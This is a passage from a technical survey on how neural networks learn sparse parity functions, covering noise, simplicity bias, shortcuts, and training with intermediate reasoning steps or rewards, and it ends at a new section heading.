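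More noise raises the first term of the bound and lowers the second. If we leave out P and the ln(1/δ) term, treat Σ as constant and choose the best σ, the bound shrinks as (A·B/N)^(1/3). For a single k-parity, the number of examples needed grows as k⁶ + k⁴(log d)². This is far slower growth in d than that of the computation needed to search for S, which grows as d^k. Like the guarantee from 2021, the bound applies only to a network that has already fitted its data.

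The correction P is the weakest part of the bound. For a sum of ten 2-bit parities on 20 bits, the fully proved bound becomes informative only at about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs. With a value of P measured on the hand-built transformer, 8,192 examples are enough, but that figure relies on the measurement as well as the theorem.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that training finds a solution that fits every training example exactly, with weight norm and sharpness both no greater than those of the hand-built transformer. Penalizing a weighted sum of the two wouldn't guarantee both bounds, because training could reduce one at the expense of the other, so Lintilhac and Shaikh state them as a separate condition. They checked this condition by training transformers on functions with D from 1 to 5, using 8,192 examples. The trained transformers'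 norms and sharpness were roughly a hundred times lower than those of the hand-built one. But they could not get training to converge above D = 5, so the check covers only functions that a transformer can learn in practice.

### Where the weights settle

A network that generalizes perfectly may still keep some weight on irrelevant bits, as long as those bits never change its answer. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that these weights are zero in one idealized case. Their network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit raises its weighted sum of the inputs, u·x, to the power k. The proof concerns the solution with the largest margin, which has the greatest confidence on its least certain input for a given total weight size. Training approaches this margin if it finds the global minimum of the loss as the penalty on the weights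 shrinks toward zero.

The reason is visible in a single hidden unit. Its average agreement with the label over all inputs is

average of y·(u·x)^k = k! · (product of uᵢ over the relevant bits)

Expanding the power gives products of k bits, and only the product that contains each relevant bit exactly once correlates with the label. A weight on an irrelevant bit adds to the total weight size without improving the agreement, so the best solution sets it to zero. For a given total size, the product of the relevant weights is largest when they are equal in magnitude. By the theorem, every active unit has this form if the layer has at least 2^(k−1) units. In an experiment with d = 10 and k = 4, the trained weights approached the predicted pattern.

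However, the proof averages over all 2^d inputs. On a small training set, accidental correlations can make weights on irrelevant bits useful for fitting the examples, so the argument doesn't apply to a network that has only memorized its training set. The theorem also requires this unusual activation function and a matching weight penalty.

Merrill and colleagues provide indirect evidence for ordinary ReLU networks. After grokking, the part of the network that determined its answers had 6 hidden units in three runs and 8 in the other two. Eight units can recognize each combination of three bits separately, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs only six, so they suspect their networks learned something similar. Four units could also compute the parity from the sum of the three bits, but training did not find that solution. These counts show that few hidden units matter, but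 not how much weight those units give to the 37 irrelevant bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh examined the attention parameters of small transformers, with about 1,000 parameters each, trained on sums of parities. In most cases, some rows of the attention matrix had large entries at the positions of one parity's bits. In one model with three parities, the sets {9, 14, 17} and {3, 8, 11} were easy to read off, but the third, which contributed least to the output, was harder to identify. The model's feed-forward layer had also learned a wave-like function, as in the hand-built solution. They stress that such close matches were rare and that trained transformers often solved the task differently.

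## Noise and easier competing patterns

Training data can contain wrong labels, corrupted input bits, or patterns that are easier to find than the true rule and predict the label almost as well. Several functions may then fit the examples about equally well. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and for functions of bits they usually measure simplicity by sensitivity.

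### Why a sparse parity counts as simple

A 4-parity on 40 bits has a sensitivity of 4, because only flipping a relevant bit changes its output, while the parity of all 40 bits has a sensitivity of 40. A random function has a sensitivity of about 20, as would a network that memorized its training set and gave arbitrary outputs on other inputs. A bias towards low sensitivity should therefore favour a sparse parity over memorization. But a constant function has a sensitivity of 0 and a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, so the same bias works against the 4-parity if either of these fits the data almost as well.

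Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for this bias in transformers and in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads its input one token at a time. They first sampled networks with random weights. When the weights came from a wide range, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, but far fewer LSTMs did. About 1 in 30,000 random LSTMs computed the full parity of five bits, but none of 10 million random transformers did. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity and the difference shrank. The parameter-space theorems by Hahn and Rofin and by Kövér and colleagues may explain the bias in transformers.

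Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, so there was no rule to find. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it was lower in the transformers once the networks had fitted every label.

### Wrong labels

In the same study, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sparse parities with and without label noise, using d = 40, k = 4 and 30,000 training examples. Without noise, the transformers generalized well, while the LSTMs fitted all their training examples but stayed near 50% accuracy on new inputs. With 10% of the training labels reversed, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at 90%, and their accuracy on correctly labelled new inputs was perfect. They had learned the parity without fitting the wrong labels, so the flip test would recover S. The LSTMs memorized the wrong labels along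 with the right ones. Results were similar for noise rates from 5% to 20%, although some transformers began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training.

The transformers' advantage over LSTMs depends on the task. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers failed to learn, and they also learned the 4-parity when d was only 20. When Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted varying numbers of blank tokens between the bits, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions, the two architectures did about equally well. This suggests part of the transformers' advantage may come from selecting fixed positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success on sparse parities, and they expect a mechanism like the one Barak and colleagues described for feed-forward networks.

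### Wrong input bits

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied feature noise instead. They computed each label from a clean input, then flipped each input bit independently with probability p. They trained the network on the noisy inputs and tested whether it gave correct answers on clean ones.

For k = 2, let the label be y = x₁x₂ and let z₁ and z₂ be the noisy versions of the two relevant bits. The product x₁z₁ is −1 if the noise flipped bit 1 and +1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − 2p. The same holds for bit 2. Because the flips are independent, the correlation between the label and the parity of the noisy bits is

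average of y·z₁z₂ = (average of x₁z₁) · (average of x₂z₂) = (1 − 2p)²

For k relevant bits, the exponent becomes k. Predicting the label with the noisy parity is then right with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^k)/2:

| Flip probability p | Correlation, k = 2 | Accuracy, k = 2 | Correlation, k = 4 | Accuracy, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 0.66 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 0.41 | 70.5% |
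| 0.2 | 0.36 | 68.0% | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 58.0% | 0.03 | 51.3% |

No function of the noisy bits predicts the label better than their parity on S. The correlation between the label and any function g of the noisy bits is (1 − 2p)^k times g's Fourier coefficient on S, and that coefficient is largest when g is the parity itself. For parity on uniform inputs, feature noise is equivalent to label noise, because an odd number of flips among the relevant bits reverses the parity and an even number leaves it unchanged. With k = 4, flipping 10% of the bits has the same effect as reversing 29.5% of the labels. The 10% label noise in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiment corresponds to flipping about 2.7% of the bits.

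Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level on parities with d = 20 and k = 4, using 5,000 noisy examples. The runs varied in starting weights and training settings. They counted a run as successful if the network was at least 95% accurate on clean inputs, which is enough for the flip test to identify S. Without noise, the two architectures succeeded about equally often. With noise, many transformers failed and some still learned the parity, but LSTMs almost never did. At each noise level, networks either learned the parity or failed completely.

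Training failed even though the data contained enough information to identify the relevant bits. At p = 0.1, the true parity matches about 70.5% of the noisy labels, while the parity of each of the other 4,844 candidate sets typically matches between 49% and 51% of 5,000 labels, so checking every set would easily find the right one.

### Why parity is a special case

For most functions of k bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is not the true function. Suppose the label is the logical AND of two bits, and each bit is flipped with probability p = 0.3. If both noisy bits are 1, the probability that both clean bits were 1 is 0.7², or 0.49, so 0 is still the better guess. Always answering 0 is right 75% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the AND of the noisy bits. A network that minimizes its error on the noisy data would therefore ignore both relevant bits.

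Label noise doesn't have this effect. If each input is mislabeled less than half the time, the true function remains the best predictor, whatever it is. This helps reconcile Peters and colleagues' results with those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose transformers, trained with 10% label noise, learned all ten of the random functions they tried, each depending on 5 of 50 bits.

Peters and colleagues proved that for random functions on many bits, the best noisy predictor is on average less sensitive than the true function. At p = 0.2, their formula gives the predictor a sensitivity of about 0.34 per input bit, compared with 0.5 for the function. Parity and the majority vote of an odd number of bits are exceptions.

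They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of 10-bit inputs, with noise rates from 0 to 0.3. Each function depended on 5 to 7 of the bits according to the appendix, though the main text also lists 8. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, with little overfitting. But they succeeded on clean inputs only when the true function and the best predictor for noisy inputs had similar sensitivity and similar accuracy on noisy data. Below a noise rate of about 0.1, the two functions were usually identical.

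This experiment doesn't isolate simplicity bias. As Peters and colleagues note, functions with a large gap in sensitivity also tended to have a large gap in accuracy, so any method that minimizes the training loss would move away from the true function.

### The trap experiment

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a function that is almost as accurate on noisy inputs as the best predictor, but more sensitive. They chose one that depends on 8 of 14 bits and equals 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are 1. With p = 0.2, the noise has the following effect:

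| Number of 1s among the eight noisy bits | True function | Share of labels equal to 1 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 34% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 52% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 64% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 24% | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 6% | 0 |

The true function and the best predictor differ only when exactly two bits are 1. On noisy inputs, the true function is right 62.0% of the time and the best predictor 62.4%. The true function has a sensitivity of 3.5, compared with about 2.6 for the best predictor.

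Transformers trained on 10,000 noisy examples converged towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but in their case it was because they memorized the training set. Peters and colleagues then added a term that depended on sensitivity to the transformers' loss. When this term had the right strength, the transformers could learn the true function.

The paper's abstract reverses the direction of this term. It describes a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the main text subtracts λ times the network's sensitivity from the loss and describes this as penalizing low sensitivity. Training lowers the loss, so a positive λ rewards high sensitivity. The main text has the right direction, since the true function is more sensitive than the competing one and only a reward for high sensitivity would help a network learn it.

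The result supports simplicity bias as an explanation but doesn't fully separate it from accuracy, because the simpler function is also slightly more accurate. The remedy worked only for a narrow range of λ. It failed for the majority of four bits at p = 0.32, where the best noisy predictor is much more accurate than the true function.

A network in the trap can still reveal the relevant bits. In the less sensitive function, each of the eight relevant bits has a flip rate of about 33%, and the other six have a rate of zero. Such a network identifies S but gives the wrong answer on 11% of clean inputs. In general, the best predictor on noisy data never needs an irrelevant bit, though it may drop relevant ones, as in the AND example. For parity, the most accurate answer on noisy data is already the true one, so success on noisy parity doesn't demonstrate a general ability to recover the true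 rule.

For parity, pressure in the opposite direction, toward noise stability, can help. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, added a training term that favours outputs that stay the same when noise affects all the inputs at once. It reduced the training time needed to generalize by about 35% on modular addition and sparse parity. For bit inputs, the stability of a k-parity is again (1 − 2p)^k. At p = 0.1 this is 0.41 for k = 4, compared with about 0.015 for a typical random function of 40 bits, so the term favours the sparse parity over memorization. Whether such pressure helps depends on whether the competing functions are more or less sensitive to noise than the true one.

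### Noisy and competing parities

Paren also studied noise and competition between patterns, again with half of each pattern's bits relevant. A pattern's predictivity is the share of examples in which its parity matches the label. Paren lowered predictivity by flipping one relevant bit in some examples, which for a single pattern amounts to label noise.

With one pattern and predictivities from 0.6 to 1, the transformers were more robust to noise than the MLPs, which often memorized noisy training sets, but the MLPs did better on larger patterns. More training data widened both differences. Paren used weight decay and dropout only for the transformers, and these also discourage memorization, so the architecture may not fully explain the transformers' robustness.

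Paren then gave the networks two patterns at once. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures always learned to use the more predictive pattern, as long as the transformer's training steps increased with dataset size. With a fixed number of steps, the slowdown on larger datasets eventually kept the transformer from learning either pattern.

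A harder test combined five weak patterns, which each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, with one that always predicted it correctly. The weak patterns had 2, 4 or 6 bits each, and the perfect one had between 2 and 14. A majority vote of the weak patterns is right about 68% of the time, so a model can only exceed that accuracy on new inputs by using the perfect pattern.

With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of their training examples but struggled to use the perfect pattern once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak patterns had only 2 bits each, the networks struggled only when the perfect pattern had 14 bits. Since the weak patterns can account for only 68% of the labels, the networks must have memorized many of the rest. The simplest weak patterns may have done the least harm because larger ones add more random bits to the input, which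 makes the perfect pattern harder to find and individual examples easier to memorize.

When every batch contained new examples, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse and sometimes learned almost nothing. The transformers didn't always learn even the easier pattern that was available.

Paren's last dataset had five patterns of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, which were correct on 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of examples, respectively. Whenever a pattern was wrong, all the smaller ones were wrong too, so voting among them could not make up for missing the best one. No network came close to 100% accuracy on new inputs. A small transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached almost 78%, more than any MLP did with that much data. The two smallest patterns allow at most 70%, so the transformer must have made some use of a larger one. With more data, the MLPs did better than the transformers.

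In these experiments, the networks used the perfect or most predictive pattern when it was small enough to find with the available examples and training steps. Otherwise, they relied on weaker patterns, memorized the training examples, or failed to learn. A test score between chance and 100% may therefore mean a network has found the relevant bits of the wrong pattern.

Bhattamishra and colleagues had tested a different kind of competition, in which the first of 30 bits determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. Transformers learned the sparse half and stayed at chance on the other, for a training accuracy of about 75%. LSTMs fitted all the training examples but generalized only on the full-parity half. Each architecture learned the rule that it also learns more easily when each rule is trained separately.

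### Shortcuts that usually agree with the parity

A shortcut is a pattern that usually agrees with the true rule in the training data but is not part of that rule. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer feed-forward networks on examples labelled by a large parity. A smaller parity on different bits agreed with the label in a share q of the examples. With q = 0.9, a network that computes only the smaller parity is 90% accurate on such data and 50% accurate on uniform inputs. A flip test on this network would clearly identify the shortcut's bits as the relevant ones.

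The shortcut has a stronger gradient signal than the true parity at the start of training. For a ReLU neuron like the one Barak and colleagues analysed, the shortcut's Fourier gap is 2q − 1 times that of an ordinary parity of the same size. With 51 input bits, a 2-bit shortcut at q = 0.9 has a gap about 40 times that of a 4-bit true parity.

Once a network has learned the shortcut, progress on the true parity slows. With the cross-entropy loss, each example influences the gradient in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong label. Suppose the shortcut is right on a share q of the data, and the network relies on it with the confidence that minimizes the loss. The network then gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − q when the shortcut is right and q when it is wrong, so each group of examples contributes q(1 − q) to the total. Because these contributions are equal, the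 shortcut's correlation with the label no longer affects the gradient. However, the remaining signal for the true parity is only 4q(1 − q) times as strong as it would be without a shortcut, which is 36% at q = 0.9 and 4% at q = 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues derived this factor by assuming that the network splits into a part that has fully learned the shortcut and a part that has learned almost nothing. In experiments with new examples at every step, stronger shortcuts did slow learning. Training time changed little up to a certain value of q, then rose sharply. Even at q = 0.99, the network eventually learned the true parity perfectly. On limited datasets, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

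At q = 1, the factor is zero, and the shortcut and the true rule fit the data equally well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a related result for a two-layer ReLU network learning a 2-parity with a linear shortcut. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the shortcut eventually suppresses the parity.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general account of when networks abandon shortcuts. It compares learning to compressing the labels, where the compressed size is the length of the rule plus the information needed to correct its errors. More data means more errors to correct, so at some point a longer but more accurate rule gives a smaller total. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence of rules on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark.

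For sparse parities, this calculation would favour the true rule very early. With d = 50, it takes about 10 bits to specify a 2-parity and 24 to specify a 6-parity. If the 2-parity is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the 6-parity gives the shorter description after about 30 examples. Gradient descent needs far more examples because it also has to find S, which the calculation leaves out. A network may therefore keep using a shortcut long after the true rule has become the shorter description of the data.

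Traces of the shortcut can also remain after the network has learned the true parity. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, some neurons specialized in the shortcut's bits and others in the true ones. The shortcut faded when q was around 0.6. When q was high, however, the shortcut neurons kept their large weights even after extended training, and retraining only the final layer could still recover the shortcut from them. Reading S from the first-layer weights could therefore turn up bits that no longer affect the answer on most inputs, whereas a flip test would not.

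## Training with intermediate steps

So far, the training label has nearly always been a single bit, the parity itself. Training examples can also include the intermediate results that lead to it, so that the model learns to write them out, as a chain of thought, before its answer. Transformers trained this way have learned parities of 50 or more out of 100 bits on uniform inputs, far more than they can learn from final labels alone. But whoever writes correct steps for the training examples has to know S, the set of relevant bits, so it matters how much of the search for S is left to the model.

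### Two ways to split a parity

Suppose S = {2, 5, 6, 9}. A tree computes u = x₂x₅ and v = x₆x₉, then the label y = uv. A running product takes in one relevant bit at a time: p₁ = x₂, p₂ = p₁x₅, p₃ = p₂x₆ and p₄ = p₃x₉ = y. If x₂ is +1 and the other three bits are −1, the tree gives u = −1, v = +1 and y = −1, while the running product gives +1, −1, +1 and −1. Both need k − 1 pairwise multiplications. The tree arranges them in log₂ k levels, and the products within a level don't depend on one another.

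When the training data contain only y, a learner has to get all four bits right at once. If u is also a training label, finding bits 2 and 5 becomes a separate problem with only two relevant bits. The same holds for v, and y is then the product of two tokens that are already available. A running product is even easier to take apart, because multiplying two consecutive steps leaves a single relevant bit: p₂p₃ = x₆. For d = 50, a learner that checks every candidate faces the following work:

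| Training labels | Candidates to check | Examples that leave fewer than 0.03 wrong matches on average |
|---|---|---|
| Final label only | 230,300 sets of four bits | 23 |
| Tree | 1,225, 1,275 and 1,326 pairs | 17 |
| Running product | 4 × 50 single bits | 13 |

The number of candidate pairs grows slightly with each step because the finished step becomes another token. The steps reduce the data needed a little and the computation a great deal, and the reduction grows with k. For d = 64 and k = 32, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible supports, but all 31 steps of the tree together involve only 96,751 candidate pairs. S is therefore easy to extract from such data without a network. A transformer trained on the steps has to learn which earlier positions each step depends on, rather than solve the original search problem.

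### Learning a whole tree in one gradient step

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a simplified transformer can learn every step of a tree from one gradient update. They also extended the hardness result for final labels, described earlier, to gradients computed on a finite training set when k is proportional to d.

For training sets of polynomial size, the proven gap between the two kinds of training is modest. With N = d^(11+ε) examples and gradient errors of the size that the step-by-step model tolerates, training on final labels needs more than about d^(ε/4) gradient steps, compared with one step when the intermediate results are available. For d = 64, d¹¹ is four times the number of possible inputs. The proof needs so many examples because accidental correlations between parities weaken the argument in smaller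 samples.

The step-by-step model has one layer and one attention head. Each step has its own attention scores for the positions before it. These scores don't depend on the bit values and are the only trained parameters. The head's output z is a weighted average of the earlier bits and steps, and a fixed function φ turns z into the value of the new step. Because φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = +1, this value is exactly the product of two bits when the head gives each of them a weight of one half. One suitable function is φ(z) = −cos(πz), the two-bit case of the wave in the one-head solution.

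During training, the model receives the correct values of all earlier steps when it predicts the next one, a method known as teacher forcing. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all k − 1 steps. At test time, the model uses its own predictions for the earlier steps.

At the start, the step for u gives each of the 50 input bits a weight of 1/50. Near z = 0, φ(z) is roughly −1 + cz² for a constant c, and z² contains the product of every pair of bits. Multiplying by the label u, which equals x₂x₅, turns that product into 1, while all the other products still average to zero, so the label provides a signal only for positions 2 and 5. For φ(z) = −cos(πz), raising the score of either position lowers the loss faster than raising any other score, by about 0.0036 per unit of score. With a learning rate of 3,000, one update puts these two scores almost 11 above the others, and softmax then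 gives the two positions more than 99.9% of the attention. The other steps learn in the same way and at the same time, because teacher forcing gives every step correct inputs.

In general the signal is of order 1/d², and the theorem requires slightly more than d² examples to detect it. But the theorem applies to extremely long inputs. When the number of examples N is of order d^(2+ε), the learning rate in the proof raises the correct scores by about d^(ε/16), and this lead must exceed ln d for the two positions to outweigh all the others combined. For ε = 1, ignoring constants, that happens only once d reaches about 10²⁹.

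With smaller learning rates and many more training steps, the method also worked at practical sizes. For d = 64, k = 32 and 100,000 examples, the model with teacher forcing learned both the intermediate steps and the final answer. When trained on final answers alone, the same model stopped improving almost immediately, and its attention was nearly uniform. Using several layers didn't help.

Without teacher forcing, the model computes each step from its own earlier outputs, including the wrong ones. In the experiment, it improved on many of the steps, but its final answers never became informative. Kim and Suzuki solved this with a filter. An untrained step outputs nearly −1 on every input, so the filter checks for this pattern on extra unlabelled strings and sets everything that depends on such a step to zero. The model then learns one level of the tree per gradient update, so it needs log₂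 k updates, or five for k = 32. The proof also assumes that the attention scores are rounded to whole numbers after each update.

After successful training, each first-level step attends to two input bits, and together these bits make up S. The model located them by matching positions to labels, but each label was the product of only two bits, and the design supplied both the multiplication rule and the number of steps.

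### Running products and sparse attention

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen and colleagues used running products as the intermediate steps. Their simplified one-layer model also trains its feed-forward layer, so it has to learn how to combine two bits as well as where to find them.

Once p₂ is known, the next step p₃ = p₂x₆ equals either x₆ or −x₆, so a single input bit determines it. At first, the feed-forward layer acts as a separate linear function for each position and each current value. One gradient step makes these functions respond to the correct bit. This gives the attention scores a training signal, and a second step moves nearly all the attention to that bit. A third step fits the output. If the data contain only final labels and k is above 1, no single token correlates with the label, so the process can't start. With intermediate steps in the data, a number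 of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

For training on final labels alone, Wen and colleagues proved a lower bound that limits memory instead of assuming unhelpful errors in the gradients. If training stores fewer than about d·k bits and passes over the data a fixed number of times, it needs a number of examples exponential in k. This avoids the main objection to applying the statistical query bound to real training, but it covers only tiny networks. For d = 30 and k = 4, d·k is 120 bits, which is less than the space needed for four 32-bit parameters. The positive theorem also has a narrow range, because it requires k to be at most d/(log d)⁴, which is less than 1 until d exceeds about 5,500.

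Their experiments with GPT-2-style transformers show the gap at ordinary sizes. For d = 30, the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with k when the steps were left out, and far more slowly when they were included. For d = 100, a transformer with one layer and one head failed to learn parities with k = 4 within the sample limit without the steps. With them, it learned parities with k from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

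The intermediate steps also made attention much easier to interpret. In a model with one layer and one head, trained with d = 40 and k = 20, each step attended mainly to the relevant bit it had to add, so the bits in S could be read from the attention map in order. Flipping a relevant bit could confirm this interpretation, since it should reverse the value at every step from the one where that bit is added and leave the earlier steps unchanged.

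Transformers can also develop sparse attention without the steps, but this takes longer. Wen and colleagues trained models of various sizes on repeated passes over 10,000 examples with d = 20 and k = 6. Given only final labels, most reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes, so these models found S by themselves. With the steps, five passes were enough. When a model was trained without steps on 50,000 examples, its attention entropy fell gradually while the loss stayed flat, and accuracy jumped once all the heads were sparse. On a million examples, the same model learned nothing and its attention stayed diffuse, which resembles the slowdown on large training sets that Paren observed.

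### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Reinforcement learning replaces labels with rewards. The model writes steps by sampling from its own output probabilities, and training makes the rewarded choices more likely. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on labelled steps. They used the tree and a one-layer model much like Kim and Suzuki's, and the supervised version worked without teacher forcing. The model learned all levels of the tree in one update with reinforcement learning, but only one level per update with supervised fine-tuning.

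The difference comes from what counts as a correct step. In the example above, the true values are u = −1, v = +1 and y = −1. Suppose the model wrongly writes u = +1. The supervised label for the last step is still −1, but the product of the two written values is now +1, so the label is misleading about how to combine them. With the reward, the last step is correct if it equals the product of the values the model wrote, so +1 counts as correct. The model can therefore learn the last step while the earlier ones are still wrong.

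Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this advantage. According to Lyu and colleagues, supervised training with teacher forcing also learns all the steps at once, and reinforcement learning can learn them one after another if the reward compares each step with its true value. They conclude that comparisons of the two methods should account for how each supervises the intermediate steps.

The result assumes a process reward, meaning a positive or negative reward for every step. Computing this reward requires knowing which two tokens each step should multiply, and at the first level this means knowing S. Rewarding only the final answer brings back the original difficulty, because the gradient again contains very little information about S.

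The theorem also relies on exact averages over all inputs and all possible outputs, and each update uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With d = 50 and a learning rate of 4, one update gives each correct first-level position a weight of 0.496. Before training, the model writes −1 at 98% of the first-level steps, which leaves little variation for the later levels to learn how to combine them. An exact average still has the right sign, but an estimate from a small sample might not.

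#### A curriculum for rewards on answers

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, a revised version of the 2025 curriculum paper mentioned earlier, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept basing the reward on the answer but changed the task in stages. Their model writes a running product by choosing one input position at a time, and a fixed rule does the multiplication. Before training, the model chooses positions roughly at random.

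A wrong choice of positions still gives the right answer half the time. A correct first choice therefore improves the chance of a reward only if all the later choices are correct too, which is very unlikely at the start. According to their theorem, direct training by plain gradient descent needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples to detect such a small advantage. With the curriculum, the model earns rewards first for the first relevant bit alone, then for the product of the first two, and so on. Each stage adds only one new choice to learn, so the total falls to about (k + 1)d² samples. A second curriculum, which gives the model the correct first steps and gives fewer of them at each stage, has the same guarantee.

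In an experiment with d = 8 and k = 3, both curricula converged after 76 samples, while direct training took about 1.6 million. Attention settled on the correct chain of positions with the curricula, but direct training left much of it on wrong links. There are only 56 possible choices of S and 256 possible inputs, so direct training needed this many samples mostly because the method learns little from a reward for the final answer. Curriculum training reveals S one bit at a time. In the first stage, a learner could find a bit of S by checking which of the eight bits always equals the rewarded answer.

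### Training data that hide the pairs

Yin and colleagues trained the tree model with teacher forcing on the mixture described earlier, in which a share ρ of the inputs is uniform and all relevant bits are equal in the rest. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for success in the limit of long inputs. It implies that training gets worse as ρ falls and always fails at ρ = 0, even though S is easier to find when more of the inputs have equal relevant bits.

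At ρ = 0, positions 2, 5, 6 and 9 contain the same value in every training example, and u, v and y are always +1. The step for u should attend to positions 2 and 5, but positions 6 and 9 receive exactly the same gradient, so the step averages all four relevant bits and gives wrong values when they differ. The gradients are equal by symmetry, regardless of the approximations in the proof, and no other training method could recover the pairs from these data either.

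The gradient still separates relevant bits from irrelevant ones. At the start, z is near zero and the model outputs about −1, but the label is +1, so shifting attention to bits that agree with one another lowers the loss. S could therefore be read from the trained attention weights even if the model can't compute the parity.

#### Wrong step labels

Theorem 4.2 also covers training data in which some of the steps are wrong. With uniform inputs, learning succeeds only if each step's label equals the product of the two tokens it depends on in more than half of the examples. Reversing half the labels of one step is therefore enough to prevent learning. The reversed labels make up 1/(2(k − 1)) of all step labels, or 0.8% for k = 64.

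This low tolerance applies to errors that all fall on one step. If 10% of all step labels were wrong at random, each step would still be consistent with its two inputs in at least 76% of the examples, well above the limit. Errors can also cancel, because the product still holds when a step and one of its inputs are both wrong in the same example.

Yin and colleagues tested 35 combinations of ρ and error patterns with d = 128 and k = 64, training for 5,000 passes each time. Uniform inputs gave the lowest test losses, except when 40% of the labels in the first two steps were wrong, and losses rose as ρ fell. Training should tolerate 40% errors according to the theorem, but its proof requires values of d far too large to test. The arrangement of the errors also mattered. One pattern, with 25% wrong labels in steps 33, 34 and 49, had a higher loss than two others that affected the same steps.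 Test loss alone doesn't show whether the failed models had found S.

### Steps written in different orders

In the data considered so far, every example lists its steps in the same order. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, studied steps that come from several sources, all correct but organized differently. They proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can learn some functions from an unsorted mixture, even though the steps from any one source would make learning easy, but parity is an exception.

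In their parity problem, each example contains a running product that may take in the relevant bits in any of the k! possible orders. Each step also goes wrong with probability η, and the error carries over into the steps after it. The following algorithm recovers S:

1. Multiply each step by the one before it, and leave the first step as it is. The result is one of the relevant bits, reversed with probability η.
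2. Add up the k results to get a number s for each example.
3. For each input position j, average xⱼ·s over all examples. This average is the score of position j.
4. Output the k positions with the highest scores.

The sum s does not depend on the order of the steps. In the earlier example, where x₂ is +1 and x₅, x₆ and x₉ are −1, the order 2, 5, 6, 9 gives the steps +1, −1, +1, −1, and the order 9, 2, 6, 5 gives −1, −1, +1, −1. Multiplying neighbouring steps recovers one +1 and three −1s in both cases, so s is −2. Because xⱼ appears once in s for a relevant position j, the score of that position averages 1 − 2η. The score of an irrelevant position averages zero.

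The method needs on the order of k·log d/(1 − 2η)² examples. For d = 50, k = 4 and error-free steps, about 200 examples are enough. The method also works when the final labels are almost useless. With k = 50 and η = 0.05, the accumulated errors make the final label wrong 49.7% of the time, but the average score of a relevant position is still 0.9.

If all examples use the same order, O(log d) examples are enough, because a learner can match each step to an input position separately. Random orders necessarily require more. Joshi and colleagues proved that, even without errors, a trace in random order gives no information about S beyond the number of relevant bits that are set, which is at most log₂(k + 1) bits of information per example. For d = 100 and k = 50, any method therefore needs at least 17 examples to identify S with 99% probability.

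This algorithm does output S, but every example in its data already contains the values of all the relevant bits. It only has to match those values to input positions, which it does by averaging, without searching over sets of positions.

Joshi and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict each next step, using error-free data with d = 100 and k = 50, 75 or 90. The models reached 100% accuracy on the final answer both with one fixed order and with a new random order for every example. With a fixed order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on k. With random orders, the number was larger and grew almost linearly with k, in line with the theory.

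Random orders also change what the transformer has to learn. Any of the remaining relevant bits may come next, so only the last step can be predicted with certainty. The best prediction for the earlier steps depends on how many of the remaining bits are −1, which requires counting instead of attending to one particular bit at each step, so an attention map may not show the relevant bits one by one, as it did for Wen and colleagues. But at 95% accuracy on uniform inputs, the flip test would still recover S from the model's final answers.

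## Whether the learned solution holds on new inputs, lengths and bit sets

A transformer trained to high accuracy on uniform strings of one length may still fail on strings from a different distribution, on longer strings, or when given a handful of examples of a parity on different bits.

### A transfer guarantee for sparse functions

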